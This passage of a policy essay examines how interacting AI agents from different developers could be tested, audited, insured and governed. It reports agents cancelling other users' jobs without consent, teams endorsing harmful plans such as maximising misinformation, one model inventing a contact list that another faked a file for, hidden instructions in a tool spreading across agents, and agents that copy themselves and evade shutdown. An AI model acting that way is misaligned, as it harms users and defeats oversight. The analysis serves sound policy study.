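Competition is meant to keep verifiers rigorous, but it also makes interaction failures harder to find. If developers choose independently and evenly among five verifiers, the most that Connecticut allows, any two developers have a 20% chance of sharing one. In the other 80% of pairs, each verifier knows one developer's agent well and the other's hardly at all. A government could require verifiers to test their clients' agents together, but they would need a common laboratory or common rules, and the market would begin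 to look like Hassabis's single body.

A benchmarking consortium avoids some of this trouble. MLCommons, whose members include AI companies and universities, publishes a benchmark called AILuminate that scores chatbots from different developers on the same hazardous prompts. To test how agents interact, a consortium could build a panel of standard agents and let each company test its own agent against them, so no company would have to show its model to a rival.

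The results would depend heavily on which agents were in the panel. For example, profnath's pricing program charged 0.9983 times its competitor's price. If the panel's standard program charges 5% more than its rival, both prices rise by about 4.8% a round (0.9983 × 1.05 ≈ 1.048), and the tester sees the spiral. If it charges 1% less, prices fall by about 1.2% a round (0.9983 × 0.99 ≈ 0.988), and the tester misses the risk of an upward spiral like the one that priced a textbook at $23 million. A varied panel would catch more, but it couldn't include every agent that a stranger might build.

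### What competitors may tell each other

American competition law could obstruct all cooperation of this kind. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others by a "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

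Under competition law, technical information is the safest for companies to share. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce that law, announced that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to cause concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a guide for companies, extends the reasoning to weaknesses in AI models, malicious uses, incident reports and defences. Talks about models' capabilities, release dates, spending on training and the pace of development are riskier, and competitors should not share prices, costs, customers or strategic plans with each other.

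A joint test can produce both kinds of information. Suppose two companies' agents, tested together in a laboratory, drive up the price of hotel rooms. A description of the fault and its fix resembles a software vulnerability report. But the full record also reveals how well an unreleased model bargains, and the test date is a clue to when the company plans to release it. If the two companies then agreed to hold back their agents until both had fixed the fault, a court might view that agreement about timing less favorably.

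Until December 2024, companies could rely on guidelines from 2000, under which the authorities would not normally challenge a collaboration whose participants together held no more than 20% of any market it might affect, as Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* explains. The authorities then withdrew the guidelines, saying that they no longer reflected court decisions and used outdated methods of analysis. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the Federal Trade Commission, dissented and later complained that the withdrawal had left millions of businesses "in the dark".

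The old safety zone may never have been worth much to the leading AI developers, though. Its limit was 20% of the market, and if six companies shared a market equally, any two of them would hold a third. A collaboration above the limit wasn't illegal, but its members had no promise that the authorities would leave them alone and had to rely on the rule of reason, as they do now.

On February 23, 2026, the two authorities opened an inquiry into new guidance. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a blog post by aicentral that criticizes the laboratories' cooperation, reports that comments closed in May and that no replacement guidance had followed by the time it was written. In September the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety. Stanley Woodward, who leads its antitrust work, invited developers to discuss any concerns.

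By then AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for something much broader, an exemption that would let them slow development together, as Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports. Ferguson objected that regulation combined with an exemption could protect established companies from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought genuine safety work needed no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. In November, most of the antitrust experts whose replies appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance or a faster way for companies to learn whether the authorities would challenge a proposed plan.

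Such assurances describe only how the authorities intend to use their own discretion, so a private company or a state can still sue. Even so, the obstacle looks smaller for joint tests than for a joint slowdown, and the public argument has mostly been about the slowdown.

### Does the third party have to be a government?

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, has asked for an antitrust safe harbour, a rule that would protect specified cooperation between competitors. According to aicentral, another group, ICLE, proposed a 25% market-share threshold for joint research. If six companies split the market equally, any two would hold a third of it and exceed the threshold. A safe harbour that helps the leading developers would have to depend on what they do together, since their market share would usually disqualify them.

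By contrast, the two authorities' 1996 *Statements of Antitrust Enforcement Policy in Health Care* protected hospitals and doctors that exchanged information about prices and wages if they met certain conditions. A third party had to run the survey that collected the information. The data had to be more than three months old, and each published figure had to combine data from at least five providers, with none contributing more than a quarter of it. The third party could be a government agency, but it could also be a consultant, a university or a trade association.

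Under a safe harbour, rivals may discuss protected subjects with each other, while under the older rule each talks to an intermediary, which passes on only what the others may safely know. A laboratory that tests two companies' agents together could be that intermediary. It would keep the full record, tell each company about the faults in its own agent, and publish general findings without release dates or scores, so neither company would need to see the other's agent at work.

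The authorities withdrew the health-care statements in 2023, partly because modern pricing software can extract more from pooled data than officials expected when they wrote them. An intermediary can also make collusion easier if competitors use it to learn what they could not lawfully ask each other. The older rule no longer gives legal protection, but it shows that the authorities once trusted private intermediaries with much more sensitive information than a list of software faults. One contributor to the Chamber of Commerce's survey thinks a standards organisation could deal with safety concerns under existing law.

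Private bodies can test models and pool reports without a government, except where the tester needs classified knowledge. But blocking a product could expose them to antitrust claims. If companies fund a private body and help write its tests, and the body then keeps a competitor's model off the market, the competitor can challenge this as an illegal agreement among its rivals. Citing safety may not be a sufficient defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Hassabis's body would therefore need clear authority from Congress or a federal agency before it could safely exclude a model or slow the industry down. Amodei also accepts that some forms of coordination will require government support.

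### Who chooses the auditor?

LawAI objects that a developer that can choose and pay its own auditor can also replace one that is too strict. This matters even if the auditor isn't corrupt. Suppose a client pays $2 million a year and will probably stay for five years, for a total of $10 million. If an honest but harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, it costs the auditor $3 million on average. If a lenient report leaves a 1% chance of a failure that would cost the auditor $50 million in damages and lost business, its expected cost is only $500,000. These numbers are invented, but any auditor faces both costs, and competition for clients raises the cost of a harsh report.

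Experience so far gives the objection some support. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group, to act as an embedded evaluator. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody in that role should have other significant business with the laboratory. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Under the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, evaluators still need its approval to publish.

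OpenAI's terms are more restrictive than Altman's promise suggested. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Mowshowitz considers the four evaluators good choices but says their access is "nothing like employee level". He also notes that none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired said the arrangement would make it easy to hide things.

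These facts don't show that any evaluator has softened a finding. METR has negotiated the right to complain publicly about redactions, and Apollo can report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, so readers would at least learn that information was missing. Nonprofit evaluators that use their own money have less to lose from a dispute with a company, but they still depend on the company for voluntary access, which it can end. Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators and auditing (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

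Hassabis's body would reduce the problem in another way, because no single developer could dismiss it, just as no single broker can dismiss FINRA. But the developers together would supply most of its money, and they could jointly press for a lenient standard when they all wanted one, such as on how much testing of interactions to require.

LawAI would instead make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer has its own money at risk, so it has a reason to find out how dangerous its client is. In the earlier example, if the insurer had to pay $500 million after a failure, the 1% chance of failure would cost it $5 million on average, more than the $3 million it might lose by being strict. It could also charge riskier clients more, whereas an auditor can usually only pass or fail them.

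Insurance works less well for very large or unfamiliar losses. An insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million has no financial reason to worry about the rest of a $5 billion disaster. Insurers also need to estimate how often failures happen, and there is little history of interactions between companies' agents. When two insured agents cause harm together, each insurer may blame the other's client, and a court will struggle to assign fault without records from both sides.

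The reply also depends on leaving companies liable. A shield like the one in SB 813 would reduce the claims an insurer has to pay, so the insurer would have less reason to check its client carefully. Amodei opposes such shields. He argues, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that companies should remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every safety law.

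## The case for company responsibility and shared technical rules

If companies stay liable for the harm they cause, as Amodei wants, they may not need any coordinator. A company that has to pay for its agents' mistakes has a reason to prevent them. Shared technical rules could then cover the few things that no company can arrange alone, such as a reliable way to tell who an agent belongs to.

Jay Clayton, whom President Trump named in October 2026 to head a federal "Super Intelligence Force", has said that a company is responsible for what its product does. This principle is simple to apply when one product does the damage. But if an insurer's agent and a garage's agent together produce an absurd repair bill, up to four companies could be responsible, because each agent may have a separate developer and deployer. Applying the principle in such cases requires records of what each agent did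 and rules for dividing responsibility among the companies.

The US government already helps with the technical rules. In February 2026, CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. The government's role in the initiative is to convene and advise, and companies don't have to follow the results.

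### What the experts said

Supporters of company responsibility can also question whether interaction failures need their own institution. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in three rounds, letting them revise their answers after reading each other's anonymous reasoning. One participant called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". On this view, proper controls on each deployed system would deal with agents that coordinate a cyberattack, and greater transparency with agents that invent a private language.

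A price ceiling in either bookseller's pricing program would have stopped the price spiral, so the case fits this remedy. It fits the diagnosis less well, because neither program had a fault for the other to amplify.

But this was a single anonymous comment, and other participants disagreed. One feared that people would come to depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that they could no longer turn the system off to find out what was wrong. Another wrote that misalignment among many agents "cannot be corrected through isolated technical fixes".

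The panel as a whole did not treat multi-agent risk as a top priority. The five most severe of the 24 risks in the study each scored at least 3.44 out of 5, and multi-agent risk was not among them. It was also not among the five risks that experts most often put in their top three concerns. At least 21.6% of the experts chose each of those five, so no more than about a fifth can have chosen multi-agent risk.

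On average, the experts gave every one of the 24 risks, including those ranked low, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. Saeri and colleagues warn, however, that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The categories also overlap, so a cyberattack by a swarm of agents could count as a multi-agent risk, a cyberattack or a dangerous capability. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about how much attention agent interactions deserve.

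The experts only partly agreed with Clayton's principle on responsibility. For most risks, they gave high responsibility scores both to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues argue that voluntary action by developers isn't enough, for the same reason that companies spend too little on joint tests. Legal liability would change companies' incentives, so this argument is a stronger objection to voluntary promises than to company responsibility. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts which precautions would work.

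### One purchase between two agents

An example from Reid and colleagues can be used to check what each shared rule would catch. A company authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware in an online marketplace, where each supplier has its own sales agent. Partway through several days of negotiation, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Suppose the price is $16,000.

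Most of the other safeguards depend on agent identifiers. Registration records who owns an agent, in a place the other side can check. Reid and colleagues want identifiers detailed enough to distinguish copies of the same agent, since a company may have hundreds running at once. In the purchase, an identifier would let the supplier confirm who the buyer is and later show who agreed to pay. It wouldn't catch the overspend, because the right agent from the right company made the deal. The link to an owner can also fail if several employees' agents share one account.

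Permission checks would catch the overspend. If the agent had to check its authority again before committing money, it would find the $10,000 limit and stop. Short-lived credentials have a similar effect. A credential is a digital pass that shows what a program may do. If it expires every hour, the agent has to fetch a new one, with the new limit, within the hour. A shorter lifetime removes old limits sooner but requires more renewals. A three-day negotiation would take 72 renewals if the credential lasted an hour, or 864 if it lasted five minutes. Reid and colleagues think very short lifetimes are a poor fit for long-running agents.

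Limits on an agent's permissions also have to apply when it delegates a task. If the buying agent asks a second agent to make the payment, the second agent should receive authority for that payment and nothing else. Otherwise an agent with no right to spend money can ask one that has it to spend the money instead. Language models are especially prone to carrying out such requests, because their training generally doesn't teach them to question whether the source of an instruction had the authority to give it. The company also needs to limit total spending as well as spending on each deal, because three copies of the buying agent could each stay within $10,000 and spend $30,000 between them.

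Communication protocols set the format of the messages agents exchange. A protocol can replace free text with a form that has a field for each important fact. Reid and colleagues describe a company chatbot that asks a booking agent for a flight without giving the departure airport or class of travel. The booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the request had been a form, the empty fields would have made the booking agent stop and ask for the missing details. Reid and colleagues cite research in which Cemri and colleagues attribute roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems to this sort of miscoordination.

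In the hardware purchase, a form would catch a missing quantity or delivery date, but it wouldn't guarantee that both sides understood the entries the same way. The supplier might count the servers as delivered when they leave the warehouse, and the buyer only when they arrive. Avoiding that mismatch requires a shared vocabulary. A protocol could also make both agents restate the terms before committing, so that the manager would see the $16,000 while there was still time to object.

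The marketplace's owner could give the manager more time by requiring human approval for large purchases, or a cooling-off period before any deal becomes final. With a day to review the purchase, the manager could cancel it. But the supplier might lose another sale while it waited, and a buyer could abuse the rule by ordering from five suppliers and canceling four of the orders.

A reputation system would discourage that trick by showing each buyer's record of cancelled orders, but it would do nothing about a single honest mistake. It also depends on lasting identifiers, because otherwise an agent with a bad record can return under a new name. Someone who can register many identities can make them praise one another, which is known as a Sybil attack. Language models also give praise more weight than criticism when they pass on gossip about other agents, so Reid and colleagues say a reputation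 system would have to reward negative reports.

Liability applies when everything else has failed. The buyer's access system caused the mistake, so a sensible rule would leave the buyer with the loss. Suppose one deal in 200 exceeds its limit and each such deal costs the buyer $6,000. The average loss is then $30 a deal, so any check that prevents the error for less than that is worth buying. The rule gives the buyer this incentive even if nobody outside the company understands its access system.

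Price collusion doesn't fit this pattern, because the companies whose agents collude gain from it while their customers pay more. Reid and colleagues therefore want marketplaces to require sellers to monitor their own agents, share the results, and accept automatic suspension when prices move together suspiciously. Customers could sue instead, but they would have little evidence if the agents never exchanged a message, as may have happened at the German petrol stations.

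### Who can apply the controls

The buyer and supplier met in a marketplace that had an owner. Reid and colleagues examine who is in a position to act in all three settings, from a single organisation to the open internet. The table lists some of their findings.

| Setting | Who can act | Available controls | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | That organisation | Structured messages, narrow permissions, full logs, shutdown that reaches every sub-agent | Good methods for testing groups of agents; shared data on failures |
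| Several organisations accept common rules | Each organisation for its own agents; the marketplace owner or joint agreement for the rest | Common vocabulary, signed records, cooling-off periods, joint tests, automatic pauses | Standards that work across suppliers of agents; test environments open to several companies |
| Open internet | Each organisation for its own agents; volunteers who adopt the same standards | Tight limits on tools and spending, distrust of strangers, voluntary identifiers | A trusted issuer of identifiers, reliable reputations, and a way to monitor or halt failures across platforms |

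The table includes any control that someone could apply, even if no one has shown that it works. Reid and colleagues offer these controls as options that could in principle address a failure, and leave each company to choose among them.

Companies in a marketplace need rules that also bind their competitors, and the marketplace's owner can often set them. For example, the owner could require every participant to sign a record of what its agents did. The signature would commit the company to one version of events that others could compare with their own, though it wouldn't prove that the record was true.

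On the open internet, a company can restrict its own agent so tightly that a hostile stranger can do little with it. A shop's assistant, for example, might answer questions about products but be unable to issue refunds. But an agent restricted this way can do much less. The company could instead let its agent deal freely with others that can prove they follow the same voluntary standards, but most of the infrastructure for checking those proofs doesn't exist yet.

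A supporter of company responsibility could reply that a company chooses the risk when it sends an agent onto the open internet, so it should pay if things go wrong. That is a fair answer for the company's business partners, who can refuse to deal with it, but bystanders have no such choice.

### The gaps nobody fills

The most basic gap is the lack of a universally trusted issuer of identifiers for agents. The technical standards are mature, but an identifier means little unless other companies trust whoever issued it. Reid and colleagues compare the problem with website security, where Let's Encrypt automatically gives any site a free certificate and has become almost universal. A commercial platform has no incentive to issue identifiers to agents it doesn't control. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding may be best placed to organise a shared issuer,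 but say that none has done so.

This gap only slightly weakens the case for company responsibility. An issuer of identifiers doesn't have to test agents, investigate accidents or direct anybody, so it could be a nonprofit like the one that runs Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. The registry that Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu propose wouldn't need a new government body either.

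A failure that spreads across platforms is harder to handle. Suppose a popular online tool for looking up market prices starts returning hidden instructions with its data. Agents at dozens of companies follow the instructions and pass them on. The tool's publisher can withdraw it, a marketplace can suspend affected agents, and each company can shut down its own agents, but no operator can stop the whole cascade. The operators also have no forum for acting together, and it is unclear whether the law would protect an operator that triggered a general halt and interrupted everyone else's business. Better shared rules could provide the forum and a common procedure. Legal protection has to come from a government, but the government could protect operators that halt their own services without giving an official the power to order a halt.

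Information about failures is scarce because companies discover many of them internally and have a reputation to protect. As a result, public databases mostly contain accidents that had already become public. Liability can make this worse because a company that reports a failure may give evidence to people who want to sue it. Company responsibility alone is therefore unlikely to produce a full record, though whether governments should make reporting mandatory is a separate question.

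Nobody can watch all the agents on the open internet, either. A marketplace owner can look for prices that move together, but no platform owner oversees agents that meet elsewhere. Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they argue that the missing infrastructure needs convening, standards work or funding that no single operator can provide, and that it will be cheaper to build now than after agents have spread.

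### When no agent is at fault

Responsibility can be hard to divide even when there is a complete record. In AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest, agents from several developers work in a shared digital environment. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it was the list, and the other agents took the file as proof the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

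Reid and colleagues can say exactly what each agent did, but it's still unclear who was responsible for the lost time. OpenAI's model invented the list, Anthropic's model created the file, and the organisers provided a shared folder that made the file look genuine. A label on the file showing who had created it, and on what evidence, might have exposed the error. The error wasted only effort, and one organiser ran the environment and could ban an agent, as it eventually did with o3. If the agents had belonged to four companies and lost real money, each company could have blamed another.

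In that case, there were at least mistakes for which blame could be divided. Reid and colleagues also describe harm that arises from many reasonable actions and has no decisive cause. They imagine shopping agents that all respond to a small price cut by switching to the same energy supplier. The surge in demand makes the supplier raise its price, so the agents all switch to another supplier, and the cycle repeats.

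Suppose 50,000 households' agents do this and a supplier loses $10 million. Removing any one agent would barely have changed the loss, so a court that asks whether a particular agent made the difference would clear all 50,000. The court could instead split the loss equally, at $200 a household, but collecting the money might cost more than it raised, and each household could fairly say that its agent had only looked for a cheaper price.

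Liability works better when one company is behind many of the agents. If a single shopping app ran 30,000 of the 50,000 agents, the surge would have been 60% smaller without it. The company that deployed the app could afford to pay damages, and it could have programmed its agents to switch at different times. As the market for agents becomes more concentrated, there will more often be a company like this to hold responsible.

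A marketplace rule could prevent the surge without anyone having to determine fault. If each switch took effect at a random time over the next 24 hours, the supplier would gain about 35 customers a minute instead of 50,000 at once, and could adjust its price before most of them arrived. Reid and colleagues list compulsory delays and automatic pauses among the controls for this kind of failure. They also suggest deciding in advance who will be accountable for an outcome, such as whoever approved or owns the system, so that nobody has to find a decisive cause afterwards.

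These solutions need someone with the authority to make the rule, such as a marketplace owner or an industry regulator. If the delay were voluntary, an agent that ignored it would reach the best price first. Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", in which many parties share responsibility and none ends up holding it.

### Agents that carry no identifier

Anyone can run an agent on their own computer with free software, and no company has to give it a label. Labels also mean little if nobody checks who holds them. According to Reid and colleagues, security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 agents each. With that many agents, one person can make their opinion look like it is shared by many people.

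Companies can refuse to deal with agents that don't identify themselves. In commerce this may be enough, because an agent has to pay to complete a purchase. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and both banks see that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase. Visa and Stripe have introduced similar systems. The buyer in the hardware example would have to use a payment system like these, whatever software it ran on. Private companies built these systems without a central coordinator.

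Refusal is less effective when an agent can pass for a person. An online shop may offer one interface for customers and another for their agents, but an undeclared agent can use the customer interface, and agents are getting better at solving the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. Harder puzzles would also drive away some human customers. The shop would be safer giving anyone who uses the customer interface only the powers it would give a stranger.

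The tools that agents use raise the same problem. Reid and colleagues cite UK AISI research on online tools built to a common standard for connecting agents to software. The share of these tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. A person may still be responsible for a tool that an agent wrote, but a company whose agent picks it from a public directory may be unable to find out who that person is. Publishers can sign their tools so that others can check where they came from, but this helps only if those who deploy agents reject unsigned tools.

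None of these measures works against an agent that needs nothing from the people it harms. An attacker has no reason to label an agent truthfully, and liability deters attackers only if investigators can find them. Companies can still defend their own systems, and the cloud provider that hosts the attacking agent may know who is paying for the hosting.

Reid and colleagues also consider an agent that copies itself, obtains computing power and keeps running after its deployer tries to shut it down. They treat this as a risk at the edge of what a deployer can manage, and suggest limiting the agent's spending and the number of copies, or using a less capable model. Under Clayton's principle, the company would have to pay for the damage if investigators traced the copies back to it. But the company might be unable to switch them off, and nobody else has the authority to do so on the open internet.

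## Do groups of agents fail in ways that testing each one would miss?

All three approaches depend on whether agents that behave well alone can fail together, and on whether those failures involve agents from different developers. If groups never failed in new ways, each developer could test its own agents one at a time. If agents failed only alongside copies of themselves, each developer would need to test them in groups, but could do so without its rivals' help.

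Researchers need a comparison to show that testing agents individually would miss a failure. Bad code from a team is weak evidence if one agent working alone writes code just as bad. The driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues had a useful comparison, because pairs of models without the special training rarely failed. Other experiments have a weaker comparison or none, and very few put agents from different developers in the same group.

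### Work that divides easily

Anthropic ran the most varied experiments, and one was largely a success. The company gave 45 Claude agents a virtual machine each, a shared forum, and identical instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. Using the Mythos Preview model, the group found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), while agents working independently found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens.

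The group found about ten flaws per million tokens, and the independent agents found about three. But the group could search anywhere, while the independent agents had to stay in the core parts of each project. Roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside those parts. Excluding them cuts the group's rate to about five per million, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on that basis. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, and the independent agents found nine that the group missed.

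Searching for flaws suits a group because one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's work. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reviews earlier studies and likewise finds that teams tend to do better than a single agent on work that splits into parallel parts, and worse on work where each step depends on the last. According to Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*, research at Google DeepMind found that whether a task splits into independent parts matters much more to a team than how difficult it is.

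### Shared code and shared budgets

Large software projects are harder to split. Anthropic gave groups of up to 80 agents twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Groups of 80 running on two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, opened 876 and 980 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) but closed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by staying in their own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents worked on each other's files and still got most of their changes accepted.

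All the games were bad, even when Anthropic assigned the agents roles or made one chief executive. Anthropic doesn't report having a single agent make a game, so the models' poor judgment about games may explain the result as much as their teamwork does. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes a more direct comparison, in which two models coding together did worse than one alone.

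In these experiments, all the agents worked for the same people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each agent a different user, which is closer to what happens when two companies' agents meet. It compared teams of separate agents with one shared agent that served all the users, in 77 scenarios with up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

In some of the scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget for running AI jobs, and each has an agent to submit them. The budget never covers every job (in one case, the jobs need 288 million tokens and the budget is 100 million), so the agents have to work out whose jobs matter most. When the researchers shared one Opus 5 agent instead, it completed work worth 64% of the best possible total. Separate Opus 5 agents reached 30% if they could message each other and 7% if they couldn't. With Sonnet 5,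 the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%.

Larger teams did worse, partly because most of their members did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, so the average number of active agents per team fell from about 2.6 to 1.6. Testing one agent with one user would miss this problem because the agent would have no teammates to wait for.

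The models also differed in how often they cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent. Agents on the OpenAI and Alibaba models did so 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, depending on the model. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. A Claude model decided what counted as consent, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against people's, so it could have favoured the Claude agents, which came out best. Runs with takeovers also usually produced more value overall, even though individual researchers could lose out.

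Some of the gaps were easy to close. When Paliskara and colleagues added a leader to the Claude teams and told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the shared agent, though the largest teams still did not. In another set of scenarios, patients' agents sought urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, where adding one patient meant moving another. Stricter instructions about booking raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. The shared agent reached 84.3% without the extra instructions, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but the teams were clearly able to do the job.

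When each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, teams of separate agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra did about as well as the shared agent, with success rates of 89.6% and 89.9%. When the facts arrived over several calls, the teams' rate fell to 44.9% and the shared agent's to 70.2%. More communication didn't reliably help. Opus 5 teams in the clinic did better without direct messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%), perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes.

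Group food orders and travel bookings failed because the agent placing the order often checked out without reading its messages. When one user asked for something specific, such as only a side dish, the request was sent to that agent before checkout in at least 94% of completed runs, but the agent had read it in only 47–67% of runs. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% for simply rerunning them.

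A platform owner could add that check without knowing who built the agents, which supports the case for shared technical rules. But Paliskara and colleagues identified the necessary rule by watching whole teams fail. They also warn that a shared workspace may lack a leader or extra guidance.

### Facts that nobody pools

A group can also hold all the information it needs and still choose badly. In one of Anthropic's experiments, four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favour the wrong option, but each agent also knows something the others don't. The right choice would be clear if they pooled everything they knew.

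Anthropic ran 400 trials per model, and the comparison is among the cleanest in this literature. Groups of agents running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups on the other Claude models did so only 17–36% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. Testing one agent this way would have shown that it decides well, but not how it would do in a group.

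*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies to mix different developers' models within a team. In one task, four agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon, and only one agent, the expert, had NASA's reasoning about the items. The team's ranking had 79% more error than the expert's own, and 82% more when the other agents were told who the expert was. The agents tended to look for a compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and teams that did this more had larger errors. Results also got worse as teams grew from two agents to eight.

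The pattern was the same in groups of four Claude 3.5 Haiku agents, four GPT-4o-mini agents, and two of each. Both models are small and now old, but this is direct evidence that at least one group failure is not limited to copies of a single model.

Pappu and colleagues also tested newer models on 100 questions from each of five standard benchmarks, and report that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of a hypothetical team that gets a question right whenever any member does. That standard can be much harder to meet than the score of the team's best member. If four models each answer half the questions correctly, independently of one another, at least one will be right 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.94). A real team that got 50% would match its best member but fall short by 47% on this measure.

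The scores below, in percent, allow a fairer comparison.

| Benchmark | Best member alone | Team | Team told who is likely to know | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
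| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

On four of the five benchmarks, the team scored within two points of its best member, a gap that could easily be chance with 100 questions. It fell far behind only in mathematics. When teams were told which member was strongest on each question, they beat the best member on four benchmarks, but that hint came from researchers who already knew how the models had answered, and a real team would rarely have it.

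The habit of compromising also had an advantage. When Pappu and colleagues instructed one agent to sabotage the ranking tasks, the group's results hardly suffered. The researchers suggest that the other agents diluted the saboteur's view just as they had diluted the expert's.

### Rules that get lost in a team

Coordination failures can waste money or delay a patient's appointment. Another worry is that a team will do something each of its members would have refused to do. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, using 12 tasks in which the most profitable answer was also harmful. They did the work at Anthropic with the Constellation Institute and MATS, a research training programme.

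In ten of the twelve tasks, agents at a simulated consultancy emailed each other and wrote a proposal for a client. Each agent had a job, such as research director or web-search intern. The briefs came from real cases in which American regulators had taken action against companies, including one over discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, a team of programmer agents built a news recommender and a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home, so the system could save money by missing cases.

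With Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. For the consultancy, ethics meant following Anthropic's published principles for Claude. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin gave single agents an average ethics score of 0.72 out of 1 and teams 0.38. Single agents refused more of the briefs, and a refusal counted as perfectly ethical. But when Shen and colleagues removed the refusals, 78% of the gap remained.

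The records suggest that this happened partly because managers split the work into narrow pieces. An agent asked only for a financial projection, for example, didn't consider whether the plan was lawful. Some agents objected by email, but others ignored them and then left them off later messages. In the news task, single agents usually added fixed safeguards against misinformation, while teams almost never did. One programming agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation, although it had written a more balanced program itself.

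This is good evidence that testing one agent can be misleading, at least for Opus 4.1. The single agents did well, the teams used the same model on the same task, and human raters confirmed the difference. Changing a team's size or structure had little effect on the result.

With the next model, Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between single agents and teams shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy task and almost vanished in the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.142 in the news task because single agents and teams improved equally. Better training of each agent can therefore improve the group's behavior too, but a developer would have to test the group to know whether it had.

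OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap between agents working alone and in teams. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics in both settings, so testing it alone would have exposed the problem. GPT-5-mini often couldn't send emails in the right format, so its agents couldn't communicate reliably and its results provide little evidence of how teams behave.

### Price-fixing and sabotage

In Shen and colleagues' teams, every agent worked for the same client. Anthropic also studied agents with competing interests. In one experiment, three to eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price and resold it, each trying to maximise its own profit.

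In theory, competition should push the price down almost to cost. If the wholesale price is 10 and three sellers all charge 15, each gets a third of the customers and earns 1.67 per customer in the market. A seller that drops to 14.99 gets every customer and earns 4.99. The others then have the same reason to undercut that seller, so the price keeps falling.

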